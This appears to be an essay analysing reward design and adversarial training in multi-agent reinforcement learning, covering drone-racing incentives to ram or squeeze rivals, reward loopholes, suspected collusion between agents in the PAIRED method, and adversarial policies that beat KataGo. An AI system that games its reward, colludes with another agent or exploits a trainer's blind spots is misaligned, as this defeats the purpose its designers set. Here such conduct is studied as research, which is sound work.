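Ramming is a better strategy towards the end of the race, when the follower has little left to lose. It is a much worse one for a drone with a good chance of overtaking. If the two drones are evenly matched and each leads half the time on average, a clean race is worth 210 points to each, and a drone that rams at the start would need to survive 64% of the time for ramming to be worthwhile.

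The 5 points for passing a gate while behind probably do more to deter ramming than the crash penalty does. Without them, a drone certain to stay behind would earn nothing by racing cleanly. Ramming at the start would then earn more on average than racing cleanly if the drone had even a 1% chance of surviving. Removing these points to make the reward a purer measure of winning would also remove most of the trailing drone's reason to avoid a crash.

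The strongest deterrent to ramming is probably the risk of crashing. A car in Gran Turismo can usually carry on after a collision, so Sony AI had to penalize contact in the reward. Small drones with exposed propellers are much less likely to stay in the air after a collision, and at least four of the real races ended with both drones out. If a simulator made drones too robust, this risk would disappear in training, and a policy could learn to ram before it flew a real drone.

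Forcing a rival into a gate frame avoids most of this risk, because the two drones need not touch. It also benefits the leader. In the evenly matched race, eliminating the rival at the start raises the leader's expected reward from 210 points to 330, provided the leader finishes. The reward therefore encourages squeezing a rival more strongly than ramming one, and the block in the real race had this result.

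The experiment did not include rules that would determine whether that block was a foul. A sport might require the leader to leave its rival room at the gate, but nothing here did, and the researchers list blocking among the skills they hoped would emerge.

Raising the general crash penalty would be a poor substitute. The penalty would have to exceed 150 points to deter a follower that survives half of its collisions from ramming at the start. A penalty that large would also apply to a drone that clipped a gate while racing cleanly, and it might make the drones as timid as the early versions of GT Sophy. It would also do little to stop squeezing, because the drone that causes the crash is not the one penalized. Penalizing a drone for causing a rival's crash would target both fouls, but the designer would need a way to assign fault, which Sony AI struggled with in Gran Turismo.

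## Four-drone races: paying for rank and charging for near misses

Researchers at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind designed a reward and a simulator for races between up to four drones. The reward penalizes a drone for flying too close to a rival, whoever is at fault, and the simulator usually ends the run for both drones when they collide. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that drones trained this way crashed far less often than drones trained alone and were almost as fast. The drones trained alone, which could not detect their rivals, still won the most races.

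Geles and colleagues finished the first version of their study in May 2026 and revised it in June. Their drones weigh 220 grams and fly three laps of a 75-metre indoor course with seven gates. Each drone receives its own position and velocity, and the relative position and velocity of every rival.

### A reward made mostly of progress

At each step, the reward adds two terms and subtracts two others.

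| Term | Amount at each step, before weighting | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained towards the centre of the next gate | 1.0 |
| Rank | 1 for first place, 0.75 for second, 0.5 for third, 0.25 for fourth | 0.01 |
| Rotation penalty | −(rate of rotation) | 0.005 |
| Proximity penalty | −(1 + 0.01 × speed) × e^(−7g), if the nearest rival is within 20 cm | 0.01 for speed and 7 for the gap g, both already in the formula |

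The gap g is 0 when the nearest rival is 10 centimetres away, which the simulator treats as contact, and 1 at 20 centimetres.

The coefficients make rank a small part of the reward. The policy acts 50 times a second and a lap takes about five seconds, so a drone earns about 0.3 points per step for progress, while the leader earns 0.01 points per step for its rank. With the study's discount factor of 0.985, a reward loses half its value for every 0.9 seconds of delay, and steady progress at racing speed is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.985) = 20 points. The same calculation gives the value of holding each place indefinitely.

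| Place | Reward per step | Discounted value if held indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.0075 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.0025 | 0.17 |

Passing one rival and staying ahead is therefore worth 0.17 points, as much as 17 centimetres of progress. In the two-drone races of Pasumarti and colleagues, by contrast, 80 of the leader's 110 points per lap depended on holding the lead. A drone in the four-drone races still gains by overtaking, because a slow rival holds it up. If it flies at 14 metres per second instead of 15, it loses 0.02 points of progress per step, eight times what one place is worth per step.

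The proximity penalty rises steeply as two drones approach each other. At 15 metres per second, it has these values.

| Distance to the nearest rival | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.001 |
| 15 cm | 0.035 |
| 12 cm | 0.28 |
| 10 cm (contact) | 1.15 |

A drone that spends five steps (a tenth of a second) 15 centimetres from the rival it is passing loses as much reward in penalties as it gains from moving up a place. A wider pass incurs no penalty, so the penalties affect how a drone overtakes much more than whether it does.

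It is less clear that the penalty covers only near misses. The real drones measure about 19 centimetres between opposite propeller tips. If the reward uses the distance between the drones' centres, two drones flying side by side would touch almost as soon as the penalty began. Something else in training, most likely the separate penalty for crashing, would then have to keep them further apart.

### What a crash costs

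A drone that hits a wall or a rival loses 1 point plus an amount that grows with its speed. For a rival, the speed-dependent part has the same 0.01 multiplier as the proximity penalty. If the two penalties otherwise use the same scale, a drone flying at 15 metres per second loses 16 points for hitting a wall and 1.15 for hitting a rival. A drone that hits a gate loses 1 point plus an amount based on the square of its distance from the correct path through the gate.

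The penalty for hitting a rival is small, but the collision usually also ends the episode, the single run in which the drone collects reward. The drone then misses out on the 20 or so points it would have earned by flying on. This loss deters ramming far more than the penalty does, and both drones lose these points regardless of fault. Sony AI found that penalising every contact made its early racing agents timid, but a drone that flies cautiously here makes less progress, which is the source of most of its reward.

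When two drones crash out together, the simulator ranks them by their progress just before the impact, first by gates passed and then by distance to the next gate. A follower that rams the leader therefore still ranks behind it. Without this rule, a drone might gain a place if the impact threw it forward or knocked the leader back.

The same rule means that a leader about to be overtaken could swerve into its rival and keep its place. It would gain almost nothing under this reward, because the reward for rank is given at each step and no steps follow the crash. But if the reward included a large bonus for the final order, the rule would give a leader a reason to crash into any rival that was about to pass.

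The simulator also lets the episode continue after a random 10% of collisions between drones, though it still applies the penalty. Real drones sometimes touch and stay in the air, and Geles and colleagues wanted the policy to learn to recover. A drone that rams another therefore has a small chance of surviving. Suppose a drone in second place can either race on or ram the leader, and it takes first place whenever it survives.

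| Choice | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Races on in second place | 20.5 |
| Rams the leader, with a 10% chance of surviving | 0.9 |
| Rams the leader and always survives | 19.5 |

Ramming is a net loss even in the last row, where the drone loses 1.15 points to gain a place worth 0.17. The fixed penalty of 1 point is twice the 0.5 points gained by moving permanently from last place to first. It therefore outweighs any gain in rank, even at the end of an episode, when the drone has little future reward left to lose. In the two-drone races, the incentive to ram was strongest at that stage.

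A drone could still gain by squeezing a rival into a gate, since the reward does not penalize it for a crash it isn't involved in. But each place gained is worth 0.17 points, so squeezing a rival is worthwhile only if the drone loses almost no progress by doing it.

A drone can also disturb a rival without touching it by flying above it, because its propellers push air downwards. The simulator includes an approximate model of this downwash. In a test with real drones, one flew half a metre below another in a circle. Policies trained without the downwash model flew at varying heights under the other drone, while policies trained with it held their height and accelerated to get out of the wake. Half a metre is well outside the range of the proximity penalty, so a drone could push down on a rival without being penalised. Geles and colleagues do not report that any drone learned to do this, and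 the reward for rank is so small that a drone would have little to gain from it.

### Could a leader gain by prolonging the race?

Because the leader earns a rank reward at every step, it might seem to earn more reward in a slow race than in a fast one. Total progress is the same at any speed, but a race that lasts twice as long contains twice as many rank rewards. The following figures compare a leader that flies three laps at 15 metres per second with one that takes twice as long and still stays in front. They exclude the penalties and assume that the episode ends at the finish.

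| | Full speed (15 s) | Half speed (30 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, undiscounted | 225 | 225 |
| Rank, undiscounted | 7.5 | 15 |
| Total, undiscounted | 232.5 | 240 |
| Total with γ = 0.985 | 20.7 | 10.7 |

Without discounting, the slow leader would finish with 7.5 points more. The discount factor removes this loophole because delaying progress loses much more reward than the extra rank rewards add. Half speed would earn more only if γ exceeded about 0.9999.

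In theory, a leader could still increase its reward slightly by braking and hovering just short of the finish. Waiting for one step adds 0.01 points but delays the rest of its rewards, which reduces their value by 1.5%. Waiting therefore increases the total only when the rest of the race is worth less than 0.67 points, or about 60 centimetres of progress. The leader would gain less than 0.67 points this way and lose most of that if its rivals flew past.

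The way episodes end makes the loophole even smaller. Training episodes last up to 30 seconds, about twice as long as a three-lap race. If a drone that finishes three laps keeps flying until time runs out, slowing down adds no steps, and the slow leader loses 225 points of undiscounted progress. A leader that slows down in front of three faster drones also risks a collision, which would usually end its rank rewards. Geles and colleagues report no drone that slowed down to prolong a race.

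### How league play works

The researchers wanted a policy that could race against unfamiliar drones, so they trained it against a varied pool of opponents. Only one policy learns at a time. At first it cannot see or collide with its opponents, and the gates are twice their normal size, so it can learn to fly the course. Then the opponents become visible and solid, and the gates shrink. Early episodes mostly begin at points around the track, but by the end of training 95% begin at the start line, from which all the drones converge on the first gate.

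In each round of training, the program draws the opponents from one of two groups. The first, chosen with 75% probability, consists of past copies of the policy being trained. The program saves a copy every 100 rounds, or about 55 over the 5,500 rounds of training. It chooses the k-th copy with a probability proportional to k^0.9, so by the end the newest copy is about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest, and the newest half accounts for nearly three quarters of the draws from this group. Occasionally racing an old copy keeps the policy from forgetting how to handle weaker or stranger opponents.

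Otherwise, the opponents come from a fixed league of 20 policies, none of which learns any further. Four of these learned alone, purely for speed, and are reckless opponents that fly as if nobody else were on the course. The other 16 are saved versions of four drones that learned together in the same races, and they add a variety of racing lines.

Training took about 27 hours on one graphics card, with 144 simulated races running in parallel. The 27 hours don't include first training the 20 league policies.

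The policy also needs to handle a changing number of rivals. Its network uses an attention encoder, which turns information about any number of opponents, in any order, into a fixed-size summary. When the researchers instead listed opponents in fixed slots and set unused slots to zero, the drones hit gates more often than they hit each other. Seeing rivals in this format made them perform worse than a drone that could not see rivals. These drones had the same reward and league as those with the encoder, so a high crash rate is not always evidence of aggression.

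### The simulated races

To compare five training methods, the researchers took four policies from each and drew 1,000 line-ups from these 20 policies. Each line-up raced 64 times from different starting positions, for a total of 64,000 four-drone races. One of the methods was league play without the encoder. The results for the other four follow.

| Training | Opponents in training | Average lap | Result in the mixed races |
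|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races, but took the most first places |
| Together | Three others, all learning | 5.02 s | Fewer collisions than drones trained alone, but poor against unfamiliar rivals |
| Self-play | Its own past versions | 5.06 s | Completed about 80% of the course on average |
| League play | Its own past versions and the fixed league | 4.96 s | Completed the most of the course and rarely came last |

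Drones trained in league play were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than drones trained alone, and they were faster than drones trained by self-play. Practice against accident-prone opponents had made the policy timid in Gran Turismo, but practice against reckless opponents did not do so here. The mixed races did favor league play in one respect, because its policies had trained against the same kinds of drones they met there, while the self-play policies had met only themselves.

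A separate test raced each policy against identical copies of itself, in fields of one to eight drones. Averaged over field sizes, league-play drones crashed in 23.30% of cases and drones trained alone in 77.99%. Geles and colleagues describe this as a reduction of over 50%, but these figures give a reduction of about 70%. The test is especially hard on drones trained alone, because identical copies that cannot see each other all choose the same line. With four of them in a race, the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85%.

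League-play drones also struggled in larger fields. On average, they completed about 90% of the course with four drones, the number they had trained with, but only 56% with eight. According to the study's introduction, league play generalises beyond the number of competitors in training. It did so better than the other methods, but 56% is too low to call the drones safe in a field of eight.

### Why drones that ignore their rivals win

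The drones trained alone won the most races even though they crashed in most of them. They were only 0.03 seconds faster per lap, which gives a lead of less than a tenth of a second over three laps. Their rivals' caution may also have helped them. League-play drones give way when a pass or a shared gate looks dangerous, but the drones trained alone never do because they cannot see their rivals.

The results resemble the game of Chicken, with the blind drones as cars that never swerve. They took first places in a mixed field but mostly destroyed each other at the first gate when they raced their own copies. Being unable to yield helped them in the mixed field, but the study does not separate this effect from that of their speed. Researchers could test this by slowing the blind drones slightly and counting how many races they still won.

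Whether this makes ignoring rivals a good strategy depends on how the race is scored. Suppose a reckless drone wins 40% of its races and crashes in the rest. A careful one comes first in 25%, second in 35% and third in 25%, and scores nothing in the other 15%. These shares are invented, but the points in the second row come from the Gran Turismo races.

| Scoring | Reckless drone | Careful drone |
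|---|---|---|
| 1 for a win, nothing otherwise | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 10, 8 and 6 for the first three places | 4.0 | 6.8 |

Geles and colleagues accept that winner-takes-all scoring may favour the drones trained alone. Their claim that league play is preferable under any scoring that rewards consistent finishing is a little too strong. In the invented example, if only the first two places scored, the reckless drone would still outscore the careful one unless second place was worth at least 43% of a win.

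The reward used in training is closer to the second row of the table. Every drone that is still flying earns a reward, even the one in last place, and most of that reward is for progress. This doesn't match the goal of a competition where only the winner gets a prize.

### Safety and the price of a near miss

The coefficient λ₄ sets how much the penalty for flying close to a rival increases with a drone's speed. It also scales the speed-dependent part of the penalty for hitting a rival. Geles and colleagues trained league-play policies with four values of λ₄ and raced four copies of each policy together. The penalties below are for a speed of 15 metres per second.

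| λ₄ | Penalty per step at 15 cm | Penalty for hitting a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.01 (the chosen value) | 0.035 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 16 |

Lower values of λ₄ produced faster but riskier flight. At λ₄ = 1, a drone 15 centimetres from a rival loses more than the 0.3 points of progress it earns in that step, so the reward favours backing off. Average lap times ranged only from about 4.95 to 4.99 seconds, while the share of the course completed ranged from about 80 to 95%, with just over 89% at the chosen value. A designer could therefore make flight considerably safer while adding less than 1% to lap times. Over three laps, however, 0.04 seconds a lap adds up to nearly 2 metres at racing speed, which can decide a close race.

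This experiment bears on the study's broadest claim, that drones can learn safe behaviour through self-play "without explicit safety constraints". The claim is correct if "constraint" has the meaning engineers often give it, which is a hard limit that a policy must never break or a separate program that overrides dangerous commands. These drones had neither. But the reward explicitly penalised them for flying near a rival and added another penalty for hitting one, so competition alone did not teach them to keep their distance.

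Setting λ₄ to 0 removes only the part of the penalties that depends on speed. The drone still loses up to 1 point per step for being close and 1 point for a collision, so this setting doesn't test what would happen without the penalties.

The evidence shows that the choice of opponents matters, because league play produced fewer crashes and faster laps than self-play, and both appear to use the same reward. The penalties may also matter less than their prominence in the reward suggests, because a crash that ends the episode already loses a drone about 20 points of future progress. The researchers could test this by keeping that rule, removing both penalties and training the league again. If the drones still kept their distance, the claim would be much stronger, though the designers would still have chosen to end the episode after a crash.

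The researchers also examined what the policy had learned about danger, using the critic, a second network produced in training that estimates the return from any situation. They varied one drone's position in the critic's input while holding its rivals still, and mapped the estimates. The values were low near each rival and in the space it was about to fly through, which supports the claim that the drones anticipate collisions and do not merely react to them. The study also lists blocking among the skills the drones learned, but the manoeuvre it analyses is an overtake.

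### Races against a champion

Without further training, the policy then flew real drones in races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Any drone that crashed was out of the race, and the study reports the average share of the 21 gates that each pilot passed.

| Type of race | Number of races | Course completed by the policy | Course completed by Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 13 for the policy, 10 for Schaepper | 100% | 100% |
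| Two autonomous drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three autonomous drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four autonomous drones | 3 | 90.9% | – |
| One autonomous drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.3% |
| Three autonomous drones against Schaepper | 4 | 91.7% | 58.3% |

An autonomous drone won each of the nine races against Schaepper. He finished second once, after two of the autonomous drones collided. In one of the head-to-head races, his drone and the autonomous drone made contact in mid-air.

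Nine races against one pilot are too few to establish a crash rate. In the races with three autonomous drones, the policy's 91.7% means its drones missed 21 of 252 gates, and the single collision between two of them could account for all 21 misses. The two sides also had different information, because the autonomous drones received every drone's position from 42 motion-capture cameras, while Schaepper flew by the video from his own drone. He had practiced for two hours before the races, and his best flying lap of 5.19 seconds was close to the policy's 5.10, so he was not simply too slow for the course.

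Geles and colleagues think the difference comes from how each side responded to pressure. Schaepper was usually behind and took growing risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. He told the researchers that falling behind at the start pushes a pilot into riskier lines. They write that the learned policy kept the same safety margins whether it was leading or trailing.

A simple explanation for this is that the reward for a place is so small that a trailing drone has almost nothing to gain from a gamble, and there is no bonus for finishing first. A human champion races to win, and second place may be worth little more to him than a crash. The comparison is therefore partly between two sets of incentives. It also provides little evidence about how the policy behaves when losing to a person, because that almost never happened.

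### Drones that cooperate only with their training partners

The four drones that learned together avoided crashes differently, by flying complementary racing lines. They almost never collided when racing each other, but when each raced copies of itself, average course completion fell to about 60%.

Suppose, for example, that the first gate has room for four lanes, and each drone settles into a different one during training. Each drone then does best by keeping to its lane, and none needs to learn what to do when another drone is in the way. If four copies of the same drone race each other, they all choose the same lane. If the drones instead come from four separate training runs, and each run assigned its lanes at random, the chance that all four choose different lanes is only 24 in 256, or about 9%.

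The lanes break no rule. They work like a right-of-way convention, which might suit a designer who always flew the same four drones together. But training results overstate how well the drones avoid collisions in general. League play makes such a convention harder to form because the opponents do not learn, so they cannot adapt to the learner's habits.

The reward also limits what drones can gain by cooperating. While all four are flying, their rank rewards add up to 0.025 points per step whatever their order, so they can't raise the total by coordinating who leads. They can all gain by avoiding crashes and staying out of each other's way, which is what the co-trained drones learned to do.

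PAIRED, the method in which one program designs tasks for two agents, shows how shared rewards can lead to cooperation that defeats the purpose of training. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, define the designing program's reward as an estimate of regret:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

where U is an agent's return and both agents face the same task. An impossible task earns the designing program nothing, since both agents fail. The antagonist shares this reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

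The method therefore needs the designing program and the antagonist to work together. Its main proof assumes that the two jointly choose their best response to the protagonist. In maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues also tried versions without a permanent antagonist, where the best-performing agent took that role. These versions trained weaker agents, perhaps because the designing program no longer had the same agent to work with throughout.

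The suspected collusion in the robotics task went further, because the two agents no longer faced the same task. Suppose the antagonist would score 80 and the protagonist 60 under equal forces, for a regret of 20. If the designing program leaves the antagonist alone and holds the protagonist still, the scores might be 100 and 0, for a regret of 100. The higher regret comes from giving one agent an easy task and the other an impossible one, so it doesn't measure what the protagonist could learn.

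To do this, the program had to distinguish between the two agents. Dharna and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that the agents had begun to move differently, so the program could identify each from its current state. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that identified it. The 2020 paper does not report any collusion.

In the robotics experiment that Dennis and colleagues did publish, the designing program could no longer favour its partner. It saw only the number of the current time step, so it could not tell which agent was its partner, and both agents received the same forces. Hiding the co-trained drones' identities would not have stopped them from coordinating, because each had only to keep to its own line. Racing them against opponents they had not trained with showed that they depended on one another.

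## Simulated sports and Go: winning through an opponent's mistakes

Training a new agent solely to beat an existing one is a more demanding test of the existing agent than racing it against unfamiliar opponents. Researchers call the new agent's policy an adversarial policy and its fixed opponent the victim. Adversarial policies have beaten simulated athletes without standing up, and have beaten a superhuman Go program while playing Go at a beginner's level. They were rewarded only for winning, and they won with legal moves that exploited the victim's weaknesses.

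### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that another team had trained to compete in simulated sports. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned through self-play against earlier versions of each other. Training the agents for these sports took between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps.

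Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it. The blocker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative otherwise. It had no access to the inside of the runner's neural network. Because the runner no longer learned, the blocker could treat it as part of the environment. If T gives the next state from the current state s and both players' actions, the blocker faces a one-player problem with

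T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v),

where a is the blocker's action and v is whatever the runner's policy does in state s. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker.

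Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games. To test whether the blocker was physically getting in the way, the researchers hid it from the runner by giving the runner's network a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real position.

| | Blocker's wins when the runner sees it | Blocker's wins when the runner does not |
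|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

The runner did much better against the adversarial blocker when it could not see its opponent, so the blocker must have been winning through what the runner saw. Hiding the opponent is a poor general defence, though, because it made the runner much worse against a normal blocker.

The method worked less well in other sports. In sumo wrestling, a humanoid that falls over loses, so the attacker could not lie down and instead learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did worse still when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a simpler body gives the attacker fewer ways to affect what the victim sees.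 A four-legged body's joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But four legs also make a wrestler harder to topple, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

The researchers then trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. When they repeated the attack on the improved runner, a new blocker won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying flat and tripping the runner. The extra training therefore seems to have fixed the runner's original confusion but left it vulnerable to other attacks.

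### How much a perfect opponent could win

Exploitability measures this kind of vulnerability. It is how much more an opponent could win on average by playing the best possible reply to a fixed policy than the opponent could secure against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, neither side can expect more than 0 against perfect play.

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Always playing rock would average 0, and scissors −0.25. Paper is therefore the best reply, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

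| Player's policy | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each move one time in three | Any move | 0 |
| Rock half the time, the others a quarter each | Paper | 0.25 |
| Always rock | Paper | 1 |

A player can get good average results and still be highly exploitable. If a group of opponents plays scissors 40% of the time and rock and paper 30% each, always playing rock earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game. The unexploitable policy in the first row earns 0 against the same group. A tournament against this group would therefore rank the most exploitable player in the table higher than the least exploitable one.

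Self-play can miss the problem too. A player that always chooses rock draws every game against its copy, and it learns that paper beats rock only if one of them tries paper. That would happen quickly in rock-paper-scissors, but in Go the equivalent of paper may be a long series of odd moves that neither copy has any reason to try.

Researchers cannot calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go, but an adversarial policy's average score against a player gives a lower bound on that player's exploitability. For example, an attacker that has learned to play paper 60% of the time and rock otherwise earns an average of 0.6 per game against the player that always chooses rock. The player's exploitability is therefore at least 0.6, even though the attacker hasn't found the best reply.

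### A Go program that passes too early

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program can play the network's suggestions directly, roughly at the level of a top-100 European player. Normally it also searches ahead, and the number of visits measures how much it searches per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits.

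The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. During search, the attacking program used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program normally searches as if its opponent would choose moves the way it does. The attacking program could therefore plan moves that exploited KataGo's mistakes. It began with a random network and trained against successively stronger versions of KataGo.

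The first attack relied on how a game of Go ends. Players take turns placing stones, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without human judgement. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The attacker secured one corner and left weak stones scattered across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo could have captured those stones by playing on, but it passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game with its stones still preventing KataGo's large areas from counting.

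This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network typically predicted a win by about 135 points, when it was one move from losing by about 86.

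### Was the passing attack only a trick of the rules?

Human Go players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead, meaning certain to be captured if play continued, and remove them before counting. KataGo would have won many of these games under that procedure. Critics suggested that KataGo had passed because it had learned to play the way people do, or because of its settings.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. They had turned off the optional features that make it pass like a person. KataGo's network takes the rules as an input and was trained under several rule sets. The rule set used in the attack was at least as common in training as any other. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that it made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% if small variations count as the same rules.

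The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake in the game it was playing, but not that the mistake matters much in practice. Even a small amount of search largely prevented it, and the attack stopped winning once KataGo used 32 or more visits. At 32 visits, KataGo still plays well below superhuman strength. A human opponent would also have had little reason to doubt that KataGo was the better player.

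The researchers fixed the problem by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had legal moves outside territory it could not lose. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule made KataGo play on in games that were already decided, and could force it to make a bad move in a standoff where whoever plays first loses stones. When the researchers repeated the attack against the modified program, they found a different weakness.

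### Capturing a ring of stones

In the second attack, the attacker first builds a small group that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. This attack does not depend on passing or on how the players count dead stones. A human amateur would see that KataGo could usually save itself by capturing the small group inside. But KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

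More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end home equipment. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost with a million. It struggled partly because the attacker had learned to set up captures that had to be prevented earlier. KataGo's last chance to avoid defeat came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture when it used 10 million visits, compared with 6.4 when it used much less search.

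If the players take each colour equally often, neither has an advantage under perfect play. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the attacker averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 per game when KataGo uses 4,096 visits. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.946, close to the maximum of 1.

Training the attacker took about 2,223 GPU days. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's training compute, although a later estimate of KataGo's total reduces the share to about 10%. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with about half the compute, won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule at 4,096 visits.

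### An attacker that beginners can beat

A member of the team who was new to Go beat both attackers, winning easily against the one that relied on passing. The ring attacker also played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, where it ranked at about novice level. It searched as if humans would play like KataGo, which may have weakened it slightly, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

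KataGo beats strong human players, the attacker beats KataGo, and beginners beat the attacker, forming a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. This cycle occurs despite KataGo's great strength, although game theorists had argued that such cycles become rarer in real games as players improve.

A human can also use the strategy, and it sometimes beats other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but even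 the best human players almost never beat these programs.

### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU days of training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

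In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences, training a new attacker against the defended program in each case. The last column compares the attacker's total training compute with the victim's.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
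| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring and gift positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

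These attackers used only 600 visits per move, against 65,536 for the victim, and took far less compute to train. Their win rates below 50% are therefore notable, even though an exact copy of the victim would win about half its games.

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This brings a group of the attacker's dead stones back to life. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network's input marks each move the rule forbids. Wu added examples of the gift attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another ring attack beat the May 2024 version.

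The second defence was meant to prepare KataGo for a wider range of attacks. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version could beat all the earlier attackers, but not the last one. An attacker trained separately, without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. It won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, so the defence did make it harder for an attack trained with little compute to work against a KataGo that searches more. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended version won 66% of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

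The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly compare distant parts of the board. The program reached top human level with 32,768 visits but still lost to a ring attack. Even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

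The 467% in the last row is high mainly because the researchers trained the transformer for much less time than KataGo, so it doesn't show that transformers are harder to attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a mixed design. Tseng and colleagues report that this design handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

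With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. In self-play, the opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way, so it may never build the rings that would reveal the mistake. League play might produce such rings, but the researchers did not test it in Go.

They also propose a standard for robustness that does not require perfect play. A program fails if someone of ordinary skill could take over at some point in the game and, without hindsight, reliably get a much better result. All the defended programs failed this test, because an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time.

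### Results from 2025 and 2026

Like the first version, the one that Tseng and colleagues published in April 2025 concluded that some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained against them. A designer who trains a program on known attacks can therefore expect it to beat those attacks, but has little evidence that it will beat new ones.

Training a new attacker for every test takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs no training and works with any type of agent. It searches for a varied set of situations in which an existing policy plays badly. However, finding such a situation is a weaker result than beating the policy from the start of a game, because an opponent might not be able to bring the situation about.

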